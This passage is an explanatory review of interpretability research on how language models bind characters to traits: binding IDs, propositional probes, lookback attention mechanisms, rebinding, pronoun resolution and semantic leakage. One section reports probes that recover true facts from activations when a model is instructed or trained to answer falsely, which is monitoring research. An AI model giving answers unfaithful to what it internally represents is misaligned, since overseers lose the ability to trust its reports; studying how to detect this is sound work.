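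An intermediate possibility is that the tag is a number belonging to the entity. Honesty would then carry the information "second character", and the ordering account would describe what the tags contain. Some evidence supports this. In their 2024 study, Dai and colleagues also used lists with seven objects but only two, three or five boxes, so that the fourth object might be in the second box. An object and its box still tended to have closer values along the ordering direction than arbitrary pairs did. However, the researchers took these values from a question that followed the text, by which point the model may already have looked up the answer. The grid is better evidence because in it the entity's number can be read at the attribute itself.

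Order is probably not the whole explanation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that it is reliable only near the beginning and end of a text, and that models combine it with two other mechanisms.

### Reading whole statements with propositional probes

If researchers can read both content and tags in a model's activations, they should be able to reconstruct entire statements. *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024) did this with Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The texts described two people, each with a country, an occupation and a favourite food. A *propositional probe* should recover who has which occupation from the model's activations on "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist."

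The method begins with a content probe for each category. The occupation probe, for example, has one direction $u_i$ for each occupation, computed as the average activation for that occupation minus the average over all of them. At every token it compares the activation $Z$ with these directions:

$$P(Z) = \begin{cases} \text{the occupation } i \text{ with the largest } u_i \cdot Z & \text{if that value exceeds a threshold} \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

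The "none" option matters for neutral characters, and it is what Bogdan and Lindsey's multi-slot probe lacked.

The content probes find "Greg", "Laura", "nurse" and "physicist", but not who has which job. For that, Feng and colleagues needed to find the directions that carry the tags. They took texts with two pairs and moved the tags to their midpoints, so that the model could no longer tell the pairs apart and was right half the time. They then measured how the average probability of a correct answer, $F$, changed when they nudged the names by a small vector $x$ and the attributes by a small vector $y$. Separating only the names' tags should not help while the attributes' tags are identical, so what matters is the joint effect of the two nudges, which the matrix of second derivatives captures:

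$$H = \nabla_x \nabla_y F(x, y)$$

They kept the 50 strongest directions of this matrix, out of 5,120. If $U$ contains these directions and $S$ their strengths, the binding similarity of two activations is

$$d(Z_s, Z_t) = Z_s^\top U S^2 U^\top Z_t$$

Finally, the method assigns each attribute to the name with the highest similarity score. In a made-up example, if "nurse" scored 3 with Greg and 1 with Laura, the probe would return "Greg is a nurse".

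Feng and colleagues trained the probes only on simple template sentences, then tested them on those sentences, on short stories with the same facts, and on Spanish translations of the stories. For comparison, they also asked the model about each fact. Each text contained six facts. "All correct" in the table is the share of texts for which a method recovered exactly those six. "Overlap" is the number of statements in both the true set and the recovered set, divided by the number in either.

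| Texts | Model's answers: all correct | Model's answers: overlap | Probes: all correct | Probes: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Stories | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Templates, told to answer the opposite | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
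| Spanish stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.06 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Spanish stories, model trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.68 |

These results depend on the binding directions. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the overlap on templates fell to 0.33, which is the score for finding every attribute but giving half of them to the wrong person. With six attributes, three statements would be correct out of nine different ones, counting the six true statements and the three wrong ones.

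The last four rows cover cases where Feng and colleagues made the model's answers unfaithful to the text. In three of them, they put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the text. In the last, they had trained the model to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. The instruction ruined the model's answers but hardly affected the probes, so the activations still accurately represented which attributes belonged to whom. After the training, the probes rarely recovered all six facts, but they were still far more accurate than the answers.

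A third test used people whose occupations went against gender stereotypes. Both the model's answers and the probes leaned towards the stereotype, though the probes did so much less. Expectations can therefore influence the binding as well as the answer. In a text with three people, the similarity scores did not clearly separate the second person from the third, and further analysis showed that the binding directions partly reflect token order.

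A propositional probe for the wallet story could correctly return "Mara is honest" and nothing about Tom. It would be much worse at detecting whether honesty had also spread to Tom. The method assigns each detected attribute to a single name, so one token that encodes honesty can never yield both "Mara is honest" and "Tom is honest". The probe would return both only if it detected honesty at several tokens and assigned them to different people. Reporting the similarity score for every name, not just the highest-scoring one, would be more informative.

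Whether researchers can detect binding also depends on which part of the activations they read. In *A Bag of Concepts?*, Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026) studied a related kind of binding, between people and their roles as the one who does something or the one who has it done to them. In all three models they tested, a linear probe recovered these roles almost perfectly from the full residual stream. When they restricted the probe to the *verbalizable workspace*, a small part of the residual stream whose contents researchers can translate into words, it did worse than on a random subspace of the same size. A method that lists the words in this workspace might therefore show "Mara", "Tom" and "honest" without showing which of them is honest.

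### Which training data produce binding IDs

Pretrained models already have binding IDs, so it is hard to learn from them how the IDs arise. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Melody Li and Taylor Webb trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right answer is "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary and were paired differently in each sequence, so a network could not succeed by memorising the pairs.

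To test for binding IDs, the researchers averaged the final-token activations over many questions about the first pair, then did the same for the second. On a new question about the first pair, they subtracted the first average and added the second. If the network used binding IDs, this change should make it give the other entity's attribute. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the network gave that attribute.

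The flip rate depended on the variety of the training data. It was 23% with a vocabulary of five tokens and at or near 100% with all the larger vocabularies. Li and Webb also varied how many tokens were restricted to one role in training, either entity or attribute. The flip rate was 100% when every token could play both roles and 44% when every token was restricted to one. With less varied data, a network could apparently rely on what it had learned about particular tokens.

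Ordinary language resembles the restricted condition in that "Mara" is almost always an entity and "honest" almost always an attribute. But it is far more varied in other ways, and Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in models trained on it.

The flip rate also reached 100% when Li and Webb repeated the experiment with a *multilayer perceptron*, a plain stack of layers without attention that receives the whole sequence at once. Attention is therefore not necessary for this signature of binding IDs. However, the signature covers only part of the full hypothesis, because the intervention changes only the activations for the question. It shows that the network represents which pair the question is about, but not that it adds matching tags to entities and attributes. How the perceptron does the task is still an open question.

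For the transformer, Li and Webb also compared "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" with "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer to both is "friendly", but Alice's pair comes first in one and second in the other. They copied the output of individual attention heads from the first sequence into the second. For two heads in the first layer, this pushed the network towards "tall", the attribute in the second sequence's first pair. In these networks the binding ID therefore marks a pair's place in the sequence, which fits the ordering account and Feng and Steinhardt's account equally well.

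Every training sequence gave both entities an attribute, so these networks never had to learn to return no attribute for an entity that lacks one. Ordinary text contains many characters like Tom, so models trained on it may have learned to do this.

### What changes when the trait is inferred

In all the experiments on tags so far, the attribute was a word or short phrase in the text, so researchers knew where to look for its tag. No word in the text states that Mara is honest, so the tag for her honesty might be at "handed", at "inside" or at the full stop. Alternatively, several of these tokens might carry Mara's tag along with part of the evidence, and the model might conclude that she is honest only when asked.

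In the closest of Feng and Steinhardt's tasks to this situation, the model read short biographies of two people and had to infer each person's occupation. Replacing the activations for a name had the same effect as in the other tasks, but replacing those for the attribute did not. Feng and Steinhardt had expected this, because they replaced activations at only the first token of a description whose information is spread over many tokens. Tag differences estimated from the biographies also transferred poorly to the task about capitals, with an accuracy of 0.47. So there is evidence that names carry usable tags when the property is inferred, but much less evidence about where the inferred property's tag is located.

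The full stop is a reasonable place to start, since Bogdan and Lindsey could read inferred traits there. But a trait can be readable without having a tag. The current-entity slot, for instance, connects a trait with whichever character the text is describing. The model could also bind the trait directly, so that the full stop contains something like "Mara is honest" as a unit. Patching could help decide between these possibilities. A researcher could replace the activations at the full stop alone, then those of the whole clause, and see which is enough to change the answer about Mara. Swapping the tags on the two names would then show whether the answer depends on tags at all.

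Under the binding ID account, the neutral character, Tom, also has a tag. The phrase "waited for the bus" may carry a matching tag, but no trait does. Feng and Steinhardt's tasks always included a match for every person in the text, so they do not show what a model does without one. The closest case is the name they removed, for which the model spread its probability evenly over the candidate answers. But that name no longer had a tag in the text and there were several candidates, whereas Tom has a tag and honesty is the only candidate. If the model takes the trait with the closest tag, however distant, it will conclude that Tom is honest.

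## How a model looks up whose trait it is

A model starts its answer to "Who is honest?" at the last token of the prompt, such as the colon after "Answer". To predict "Mara" there, it uses attention to bring information forward from the story. The lookup therefore depends on which earlier tokens the last token attends to and what it copies from them.

Every layer contains many *attention heads*, each of which moves information in its own way. A head multiplies the residual stream at each token by three learned matrices to get a *query* $q$, a *key* $k$ and a *value* $v$. To update token $t$, it gives each token $s$ up to that point the weight

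$$\alpha_{t \to s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{s'} \exp(q_t \cdot k_{s'} / \sqrt{d})}$$

where $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The head then averages the values with these weights and adds the result, after one more matrix multiplication, to the residual stream at $t$. Queries and keys determine where the head looks, and values determine what it brings back.

### Pointers and addresses

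*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces a lookup of this kind from start to finish and calls it a *lookback*. The model makes two copies of some reference information, such as "first character". One copy, the *address*, goes to a token in the story that also holds the content to be retrieved, the *payload*. The other copy, the *pointer*, goes to a token in or after the question. The pointer shapes a query and the address shapes a key, so when they match, attention brings the payload to the pointer's token. This suits a model that processes the story before the question, because it can label information without predicting which part it will need.

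In the stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does, and the model is asked what one of them believes a container holds. The most detailed results come from Llama-3-70B-Instruct, using 80 stories per experiment, all of which the model answered correctly without intervention.

The last stage of the lookup is the *answer lookback*. Suppose the question is about Carla's cup and the right answer is "coffee". The researchers wrote a second story that introduced Carla and her cup first and changed the drinks, which made the right answer "tea". They then copied the activation at the final token from the second story into the run on the original. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" every time, so the final token must already have contained the drink. When they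 copied it between layers 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the final token apparently encodes only "the first drink", which is tea in the second story but beer in the original. The model replaces this ordering ID with the drink itself between layers 52 and 56.

The ordering ID comes from an earlier stage, the *binding lookback*. In layers 20 to 34, the characters and containers have their own ordering IDs. In layers 33 to 38, copies of these IDs are present at the drink's token, where they form an address next to the drink's own ordering ID. The question mentions Carla and the cup again, and copies of their ordering IDs reach the final token by layer 34. Together, these copies point to the drink whose address has the same character and container IDs.

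To test this, the researchers reversed the story's two sentences and copied each drink's activations from the reversed version onto the same word in the original. This changed the ordering information but not the words, and the model answered with the other drink, most reliably in layers 33 to 38. Changing the ordering IDs on the characters and containers had the same effect only when the researchers held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise, the change reached both the address and the pointer, so they still matched.

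In the wallet story, the ordering ID for "first character" would presumably be at the end of Mara's sentence, next to the record of honesty. Prakash and colleagues gave the model a character and asked for a drink, but "Who is honest?" gives the trait and asks for the character. The model would first have to match "honest" to the record in Mara's sentence and then use the ordering ID there to recover her name.

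### When one character can see another

In some of the stories, one character could observe the other's actions. If Bob can see Carla, he also has a belief about her cup. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model handles this with a further lookup, the *visibility lookback*. The model forms a tag at the sentence about who can see whom, then uses it at later tokens to retrieve information about the observed character.

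Replacing the activations of the visibility sentence changed the model's answer in layers 10 to 23, and replacing those of the question and answer tokens changed it after layer 31. In the layers between, changing the answer required replacing both, as one would expect if an address and a pointer have to match. The researchers are less certain about the payload, but blocking parts of the attention suggested that it is the observed character's ordering ID, which could let the model retrieve Carla's drink when asked about Bob.

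This result is right for beliefs but would be wrong for traits. If Tom had watched Mara hand in the wallet, he would know what she had done, but watching her would not make him more honest. A model that used the same lookup for traits would attribute her honesty to him as well.

### Positional, lexical and reflexive retrieval

A pointer can contain something other than an ordering ID. Gur-Arieh and colleagues distinguish three mechanisms, which are easiest to see in a text where Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. When the question is what Tim loves, the mechanisms work as follows:

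- The *positional* mechanism stores the place of Tim's pair in the list, the fourth, and retrieves the food or drink at that place.
- The *lexical* mechanism stores the name "Tim" and retrieves the item bound to it.
- The *reflexive* mechanism stores a pointer to "tea" itself, which an earlier step has already found.

The reflexive mechanism is useful when the model is asked who loves tea. The causal mask prevents the earlier token "Tim" from receiving information about "tea", so the model cannot find the name by searching for a token marked "tea". Instead, it uses "tea" to retrieve a pointer to "Tim", then follows the pointer to the name.

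Normally all three mechanisms give the same answer. To separate them, the researchers wrote a second text in which Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asked what Ann loves. They copied the activation at the final token into the run on the first text, just before the layer where the model retrieves the answer. The model's new answer then depends on what that activation contained:

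| Mechanism | Content of the copied activation | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | "Ann" | Ale |
| Reflexive | Pointer to "pie" | Pie |

In this design, "pie" is also the right answer to the second text, so the activation might contain the answer itself rather than a pointer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore replaced "pie" with "cod", a word that the first text did not contain. The model did not answer "cod" when they copied the activation just before retrieval, but it did when they copied it one layer later. The earlier activation must therefore have contained a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the first text.

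### How the mix changes with the list

Earlier studies found that the positional mechanism explained the answers well in lists of two or three groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used lists of 20 groups, each with three items, and found that it still dominated at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it explained only about 20% of the answers from gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model. When none of the mechanisms predicted the exact answer, the model often chose one close to the position that the positional mechanism indicated, so it seems to store middle positions only approximately.

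The other two mechanisms compensate for this. If the question asks for the last item in a group, the model mainly uses the lexical mechanism, and if it asks for the first, the model uses the reflexive one. It uses both for the middle item. The same general pattern appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

They then combined the mechanisms in one equation, which gives each group $i$ in a list of $n$ groups a score:

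$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, and its width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise, so the lexical and reflexive terms each add a bonus to only one group. The formula adds the three terms, although the researchers also saw the mechanisms strengthen or weaken one another when they pointed to nearby groups.

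To fit the weights, they ran 150 patching experiments for each of the 8,000 combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, and averaged the model's probabilities over the 20 groups. They fitted the equation to 70% of the combinations and kept the rest for validation and testing. The table shows how closely the equation matches gemma-2-2b-it on one task, measured by Jensen–Shannon similarity, which is 1 for identical distributions. The columns show which item of the group the question asked for.

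| Version of the equation | First item | Middle item | Last item |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the positional mechanism | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the lexical mechanism | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive mechanism | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| One exact position only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

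A purely positional account that always picks one exact place predicted the model's answers slightly worse than assigning equal probabilities did, because it gives that place a high probability even when the model's answers are spread over several groups.

The mix of mechanisms also changes when other text separates the groups. The lexical mechanism weakened as the number of filler sentences grew. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. A model that handles the two-sentence wallet story might therefore fail on a long story with the same two characters.

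These texts all stated their attributes explicitly, but the results suggest that a model could handle two questions about Mara differently. "Is Mara honest?" gives the name, which comes first in her sentence, so the lexical mechanism can use it to retrieve a trait bound to it. The answer to "Who is honest?" is the name itself, so the reflexive mechanism should matter more. In a two-character story, the positional mechanism should help with both questions, because each character is at one end of the list. If Mara were in the middle of a long list, an imprecise positional signal could lead the model to one of her neighbours instead.

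### Which record of the trait the model uses

Mara's honesty may be readable at the end of her own sentence and, through the prior-entity slot, on Tom's tokens. Bogdan and Lindsey ran four experiments on Qwen3-32B to find out which of these two records a model uses. Each experiment had 200 trials with lists of six characters, with one short sentence describing each character. In a typical list, Alice is tall, Bob is cool, Carol is funny and David is brave, in that order. All four experiments used stated traits rather than inferred ones.

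In the two patching tests described earlier, copying characters' own tokens changed the model's answers about whether anyone was tall and who the tall character was. The researchers also copied the tokens of the characters who came next. In the first test, they copied the four tokens of Bob's sentence from a list in which Alice was tall. These tokens should have carried the record that the previous character was tall, but copying them had virtually no effect. In the second test, Alice and Carol had traded traits in the source list, and copying the tokens of Bob and David, who come directly after them, had no effect either. The model evidently did not use the prior-entity record for these questions.

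The prior-entity record does help with questions about the relation between neighbours. For the question "Who came after Alice?", the researchers swapped Alice and Carol in the source list, which changed the right answer from Bob to David. This time, copying Bob's and David's tokens moved the answer towards David. The effect was larger when the researchers copied only the keys than when they copied only the values. Since keys determine where attention goes, the model probably finds Bob by searching for tokens marked "the previous character is Alice".

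The fourth experiment asked whether any adjacent characters had opposite traits. Here Bogdan and Lindsey used steering, because patching Bob's tokens from a list with a conflict would also have copied any sign of the conflict that the model had already computed. From 1,000 lists, they calculated $v^{\text{prior}}(x)$, the average activation at a trait word when the previous character had trait $x$. If Alice is tall and Bob is cool, they added the following vector at the word "cool":

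$$\Delta = 0.1\,\big(v^{\text{prior}}(\text{uncool}) - v^{\text{prior}}(\text{tall})\big)$$

Adding the vector changes the record of Alice from tall to uncool, which conflicts with Bob's trait. This made the model more likely to report a conflict, and steering in the opposite direction made it less likely. The vector worked only when the researchers added it to the input of the feed-forward step, not to the keys and values. This suggests that the feed-forward step compares the two characters' traits on Bob's own token. Steering Alice's trait word gave no clear result because both directions made "yes" more likely, probably by disrupting the model generally.

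For the wallet story, these results suggest that the model's answers to "Is anyone honest?" and "Who is honest?" depend on Mara's own sentence. The information about her honesty on Tom's tokens is therefore unlikely to make the trait spread to him when the questions are this direct, though it might matter more if a question asked the model to compare the two characters. None of the experiments asked whether a particular named character had a trait, so they don't show how the model would answer "Is Tom honest?"

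### Changing a binding after the fact

A later sentence may change which character has the trait. The wallet story might continue, "In fact, it was Tom who handed in the wallet, and Mara who waited for the bus." The model could then store a corrected version of the whole situation, or keep the old records and apply the correction when asked a question.

In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) found evidence for the second option. In their texts, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and an instruction then swaps the contents of R and S. They propose that the objects keep their original binding IDs and that the swap changes only which ID the model looks for. If R, S and T have the IDs 0, 1 and 2, the model now looks for 1 when asked about R, 0 when asked about S, and still 2 when asked about T. When asked about Box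 R, it therefore finds the sock where the text first mentioned it.

Patching supported this account. Information about the sock travelled directly from its original mention to the answer, while information about the boxes passed through the swap instruction. If the model had stored a corrected version of the situation, the full stop after that instruction should have contained it. But patching the full stop mainly affected the answer about the box in question, while patching the colon before the answer had stronger effects for all three boxes.

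In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer correctly 89% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Within this circuit, Oh and Demberg identified a group of heads that determine where attention goes. Shifting the binding IDs in either these heads' queries or their keys redirected attention to the other object. Shifting both made the queries and keys match again, and attention hardly moved. In the two Llama models, the keys had most of the influence and the effects did not cancel.

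Removing a binding is less reliable. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* studies texts that describe putting objects in boxes and later taking some out. It finds that a model marks a removed object with a tag that makes the object a less likely answer. The tag does not specify the box, so removing an object from one box can suppress it everywhere. The original test texts never contained the same object twice, so suppressing a removed object everywhere gave the right answer and hid the flaw.

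The researchers therefore wrote 300 new texts for each of three situations in which suppressing an object everywhere would be wrong. The table shows how often the models made this error:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes a hat from a box that never contained it | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes contain a pill and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

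Erasing the tag at the object's name in the removal instruction restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the errors in the first two situations. Erasing the corresponding information at the box's label had no effect on removal, so here, as with the prior-entity slot, a probe could read information that the model did not use.

The hat example comes closest to the case of a neutral character. If a story included the sentence "Nothing suggests that Tom is honest", a similar tag on the word "honest" might make a model less likely to call Mara honest, even though the sentence isn't about her. It is unclear whether this would happen with an inferred trait, because the sentence about Mara doesn't contain the word.

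### When the lookup should find nothing

"Is Tom honest?" names both a character and a trait, so a model could start its search from either. If it starts from Tom, the positional or lexical mechanism should lead to his sentence, which only describes him waiting for a bus. The remaining layers would then have to treat this as no evidence of honesty. If the positional signal is imprecise, the model might also retrieve information from Mara's sentence, which is next to his.

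If the model starts its lookup from "honest", it should reach the record in Mara's sentence. To answer correctly whether Tom is honest, it must also retrieve whose record it is and compare that name with Tom. Without the comparison, it is in effect answering "Is anyone honest?", and its "yes" wrongly spreads Mara's trait to Tom.

The safest search would use both the name and the trait, as the binding lookback uses both a character and a container. In one example, Bob fills a bottle, Carla fills a cup, and neither can see the other. A question about what Bob believes the cup contains has no match, because no drink has an address with the ordering IDs of both Bob and the cup. The correct answer in this task is "unknown".

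The closest available evidence on Tom's case comes from two experiments by Prakash and colleagues. In the first, they changed the ordering ID of the character in the question to that of the other character, and the answer changed from "unknown" to a drink. The "unknown" therefore depended on a failure to match the right character, not just on the wording of the question. In the second, the question was about a character the story did not mention. Copying in that character's activations from a story that did mention him also changed the answer from "unknown" to a drink.

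The prompt told the model to answer "unknown" when a character had no belief about a container, and the drinks were stated rather than left for the model to infer. A model might guess more often without that instruction, or when it has to infer the trait. Smaller models also did poorly on the task as a whole. When neither character could see the other, Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% of the questions correctly, compared with 95% for the 70B version.

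It is also unclear how a model turns a failed match into the word "unknown". Prakash and colleagues' proposed algorithm has a rule for each of the two possible matches but none for a missing one. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' equation also leaves no room for a missing match, because it divides all the probability among the groups in the list. An attention head's weights always add up to 1, so a head with no good match for Tom still attends to something. Either the tokens it attends to must contribute little, or a later step must detect the poor match.

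The ordering-ID experiment would be easy to adapt to the wallet story. If a model correctly answers that there is no evidence about Tom, a researcher could replace the ordering ID of "Tom" in the question with that of "Mara". If the answer changed to "yes", that would indicate that the correct answer had depended on a failed match. If it stayed the same, that would suggest that the model had reached it some other way.

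## Why a neutral second character can be given the trait

If a model answers that Tom is honest, the mistake could have arisen at several points between the wallet sentence and the answer. There are at least five possible routes:

- The model records Mara's honesty on Tom's tokens and later reads it as his.
- The model looks Tom up by his place in the text and lands on Mara's sentence.
- A pronoun or a shared clause makes it hard to work out who handed in the wallet.
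- The model notices honesty somewhere in the text and says yes about anyone.
- Tom's name or role carries a stereotype, which fills the gap that the story leaves.

All five routes are still hypotheses for the wallet story, because none of the experiments on them combines an inferred trait with a neutral second character. Only Bogdan and Lindsey's probes involve inferred character traits, and they are relevant to the route that relies on a record on Tom's tokens. The evidence on the other routes comes from stated facts, pronouns, food preferences and guesses about gender. Researchers could still tell the routes apart, because they predict errors in different versions of the story.

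### A record of Mara on Tom's tokens

The prior-entity slot makes this route possible because, on Tom's tokens, it records "the previous character is honest". If a later step treated that record as "the current character is honest", the model would assign the trait to Tom as well.

Most of the evidence is against it. In the patching tests, Qwen3-32B did not use the prior-entity record when asked whether anyone was tall or who the tall character was. Bogdan and Lindsey also briefly mention asking models to recite a whole list of characters. When steered with prior-entity directions, the models still recited the original list. This task is closer to Tom's case than the two questions are, because it requires giving each named character a trait. But unlike Tom, every character on the list had a trait of their own, which could have outweighed a weak signal from the character before.

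This route predicts that honesty will spread only forwards, and mainly to the character directly after Mara. If a third character came between her and Tom, that character should be more likely than Tom to be wrongly given the trait. Mara should not come first in such a test, because the first character's trait persists. The error should also be more common when a question compares the two characters, because models do use the prior-entity record for relations between neighbours.

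### Imprecise lookup by position

Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that lookup by position is imprecise in the middle of long lists, so this route is unlikely to matter in a story with two characters. If a story had twenty characters and Mara came tenth, a lookup for the ninth or eleventh might reach her sentence instead.

The spread would then affect neighbours on both sides of Mara and weaken with distance, while the prior-entity record could only affect characters after her. The model might also answer "Who is honest?" with a neighbour's name, which would be a swap.

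A long distance between the story and the question can also make lookup fail. In one synthetic binding task in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B answered none of 400 questions correctly when the relevant binding was far away. Restating the binding near the question raised the number to 399. A similar reminder of who did what could be added near the question in a long version of the wallet story. If the error about Tom disappeared, faulty lookup would be a likely cause. The reminder should have little effect on a model that answers yes whenever it has detected the trait.

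### Two people in one clause

In the original story, only Mara can be the person who handed in the wallet. Other wordings make this harder to work out. In "Mara returned and Tom noticed the lost wallet," the model has not yet reached "wallet" when it processes "returned". It can connect Mara to returning the wallet only at "wallet" or later, where it must also connect Tom to noticing it.

Bogdan and Lindsey tested this kind of sentence. In a typical prompt, Alice prepares food and Bob consumes it, while Bob prepares drinks and Alice consumes them. The model then had to complete a sentence about one of the four pairings of person and action, such as what Bob prepares (drinks). The researchers used 100 texts with four questions each, making 400 prompts, and counted only answers that named one of the two objects. Every model gave such an answer for at least 79% of the prompts.

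They also ran two control conditions. The *separated* version gave each fact its own sentence, as in "Alice prepares food." The *flipped* version put the object first, as in "Food is prepared by Alice and consumed by Bob." In the flipped version, the model can connect food and preparing at "Alice", then food and consuming at "Bob", so no single token has to represent both facts.

Most models were almost perfect on the separated version, and they did much better on the flipped version than on the original. The difficulty therefore comes from having to form two bindings at the same token, not from the number of facts. On the original version, Qwen3-32B barely beat the 50% expected by chance. Much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, also made regular errors. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, two of the newest commercial models in the test,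 succeeded most consistently.

An accuracy of 75% would not show that a model can do the task. Suppose it forms only one binding for each object, for example that Bob consumes food and Alice consumes drinks. It then answers both questions about consuming correctly and has to guess on the two about preparing. Its expected accuracy is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 0.75$$

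It is not clear how the newer models succeed. Bogdan and Lindsey suggest that these models might compress each person and verb into one vector, keep the two pairs in separate slots on the same token, or put one pair on "food" and the other on the full stop. A model that reasons in writing before it answers can also avoid the problem by splitting the sentence in two.

The test used stated actions, and both people did something relevant. Still, it is good evidence that a shared clause can break the connection between person and action, which an inferred trait depends on. If a model encodes that someone returned the wallet but not who, it may attribute the act to Tom, which would produce a swap. The error should disappear when each character has a separate sentence.

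### Pronouns and the wrong actor

A pronoun can also obscure who acted. Consider this version of the story:

> Mara found a wallet while Anna waited for the bus. She handed it in with the cash still inside.

Most readers will take "she" to mean Mara, because Mara had the wallet. A model that links a pronoun to the last person mentioned would conclude that Anna is honest.

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) studies a related problem, in which a model must keep using the pronoun that a text has already used for a person. In an earlier study by Gautam and colleagues, adding one sentence about another person with a different pronoun reduced models' accuracy by 34%, although people make almost no mistakes on such texts.

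In one example, the text uses "they" for a technician and then "she" for a customer. The model has to supply the pronoun in a later sentence about the technician. Trinley and colleagues considered three mechanisms, each of which predicts a different answer:

| Mechanism | What the model does | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Group binding | Retrieves the pronoun the text used for the technician | they |
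| Recency | Repeats the latest pronoun | she |
| Stereotype | Uses the pronoun it associates with technicians | he |

The researchers looked for these mechanisms inside six models using a method that learns a rotation of the residual stream. They replaced some of the rotated values with those from a second text, rotated the result back, and checked whether the model's answer changed as a mechanism predicted. Each mechanism passed this test at some layer in every model. At the best layer, the answer changed as predicted in 62% to 100% of cases for group binding, 64% to 100% for recency and 60% to 90% for stereotype. These figures come from mixed data in which two mechanisms sometimes predict the same pronoun, so they do not prove that the three are separate. In a further check, recency behaved differently from the other two, while group binding and stereotype overlapped.

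They then tested how well the mechanisms jointly predict the answers of ten models. If group binding, recency and stereotype predict the pronouns $g$, $r$ and $s$, the score of each possible pronoun $a$ is

$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

The predicted probabilities had a Jensen–Shannon similarity of 0.915 to 0.995 with the models' actual probabilities after patching. A version with group binding alone already reached 0.70 to 0.98, so the differences between versions are more informative than the high similarity itself. Leaving out group binding changed the similarity by no more than 0.024 in any model, and sometimes improved it. Leaving out both recency and stereotype lowered it in nine of the ten models, with the largest drop in Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.915 to 0.700. The models therefore seem to rely more on these two shortcuts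 than on what the text says about the technician.

The mechanisms also compete. Trinley and colleagues looked for attention heads that copy an occupation and its pronoun as a unit, and for others that repeat the latest pronoun. Switching off 11 heads of the first kind reduced the accuracy of OLMo-2-1B from 0.94 to 0.16, while switching off 11 random heads reduced it by only 0.07. In Qwen2.5-7B, switching off a single head that repeats pronouns raised accuracy from 0.46 to 0.90. Each result comes from just 50 examples.

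In these tasks the model is given the person and has to choose a pronoun. In the story about Mara and Anna it is given the pronoun and has to identify the person, which it might do differently. Trinley and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which make other kinds of mistakes on this task. If recency does affect which character the model gives a trait to, the typical error will be to give it to whoever was mentioned last before the pronoun. Replacing "she" with "Mara" should remove this error.

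### Noticing the trait and saying yes

A model may fail to use the binding at all. It then answers "yes" when asked whether any given character is honest, because honesty came up in the text.

Research on *semantic leakage* makes it plausible that a model could give the trait to the neutral character. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) found that irrelevant words in a prompt influence what models write next. They measured this effect in 13 models. For example, a model told that a man likes yellow may write that he drives a school bus. One could defend that answer as an exaggerated attempt to infer what kind of person he is.

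Chen, West and Gonen (2026), in *Guilt by Association*, tested that defence by prompting models about either the person with a stated preference or someone else. In both kinds of prompt, Henry likes koalas, but the model completes a sentence about Henry's favourite food in one and Michael's in the other. They used 246 prompts of each kind with nine models, and compared each completion with one written without the first sentence. The *leak rate* is the share of cases in which the koala sentence brought the completion closer in meaning to "koalas", with ties counting as half. By chance it would be 50%.

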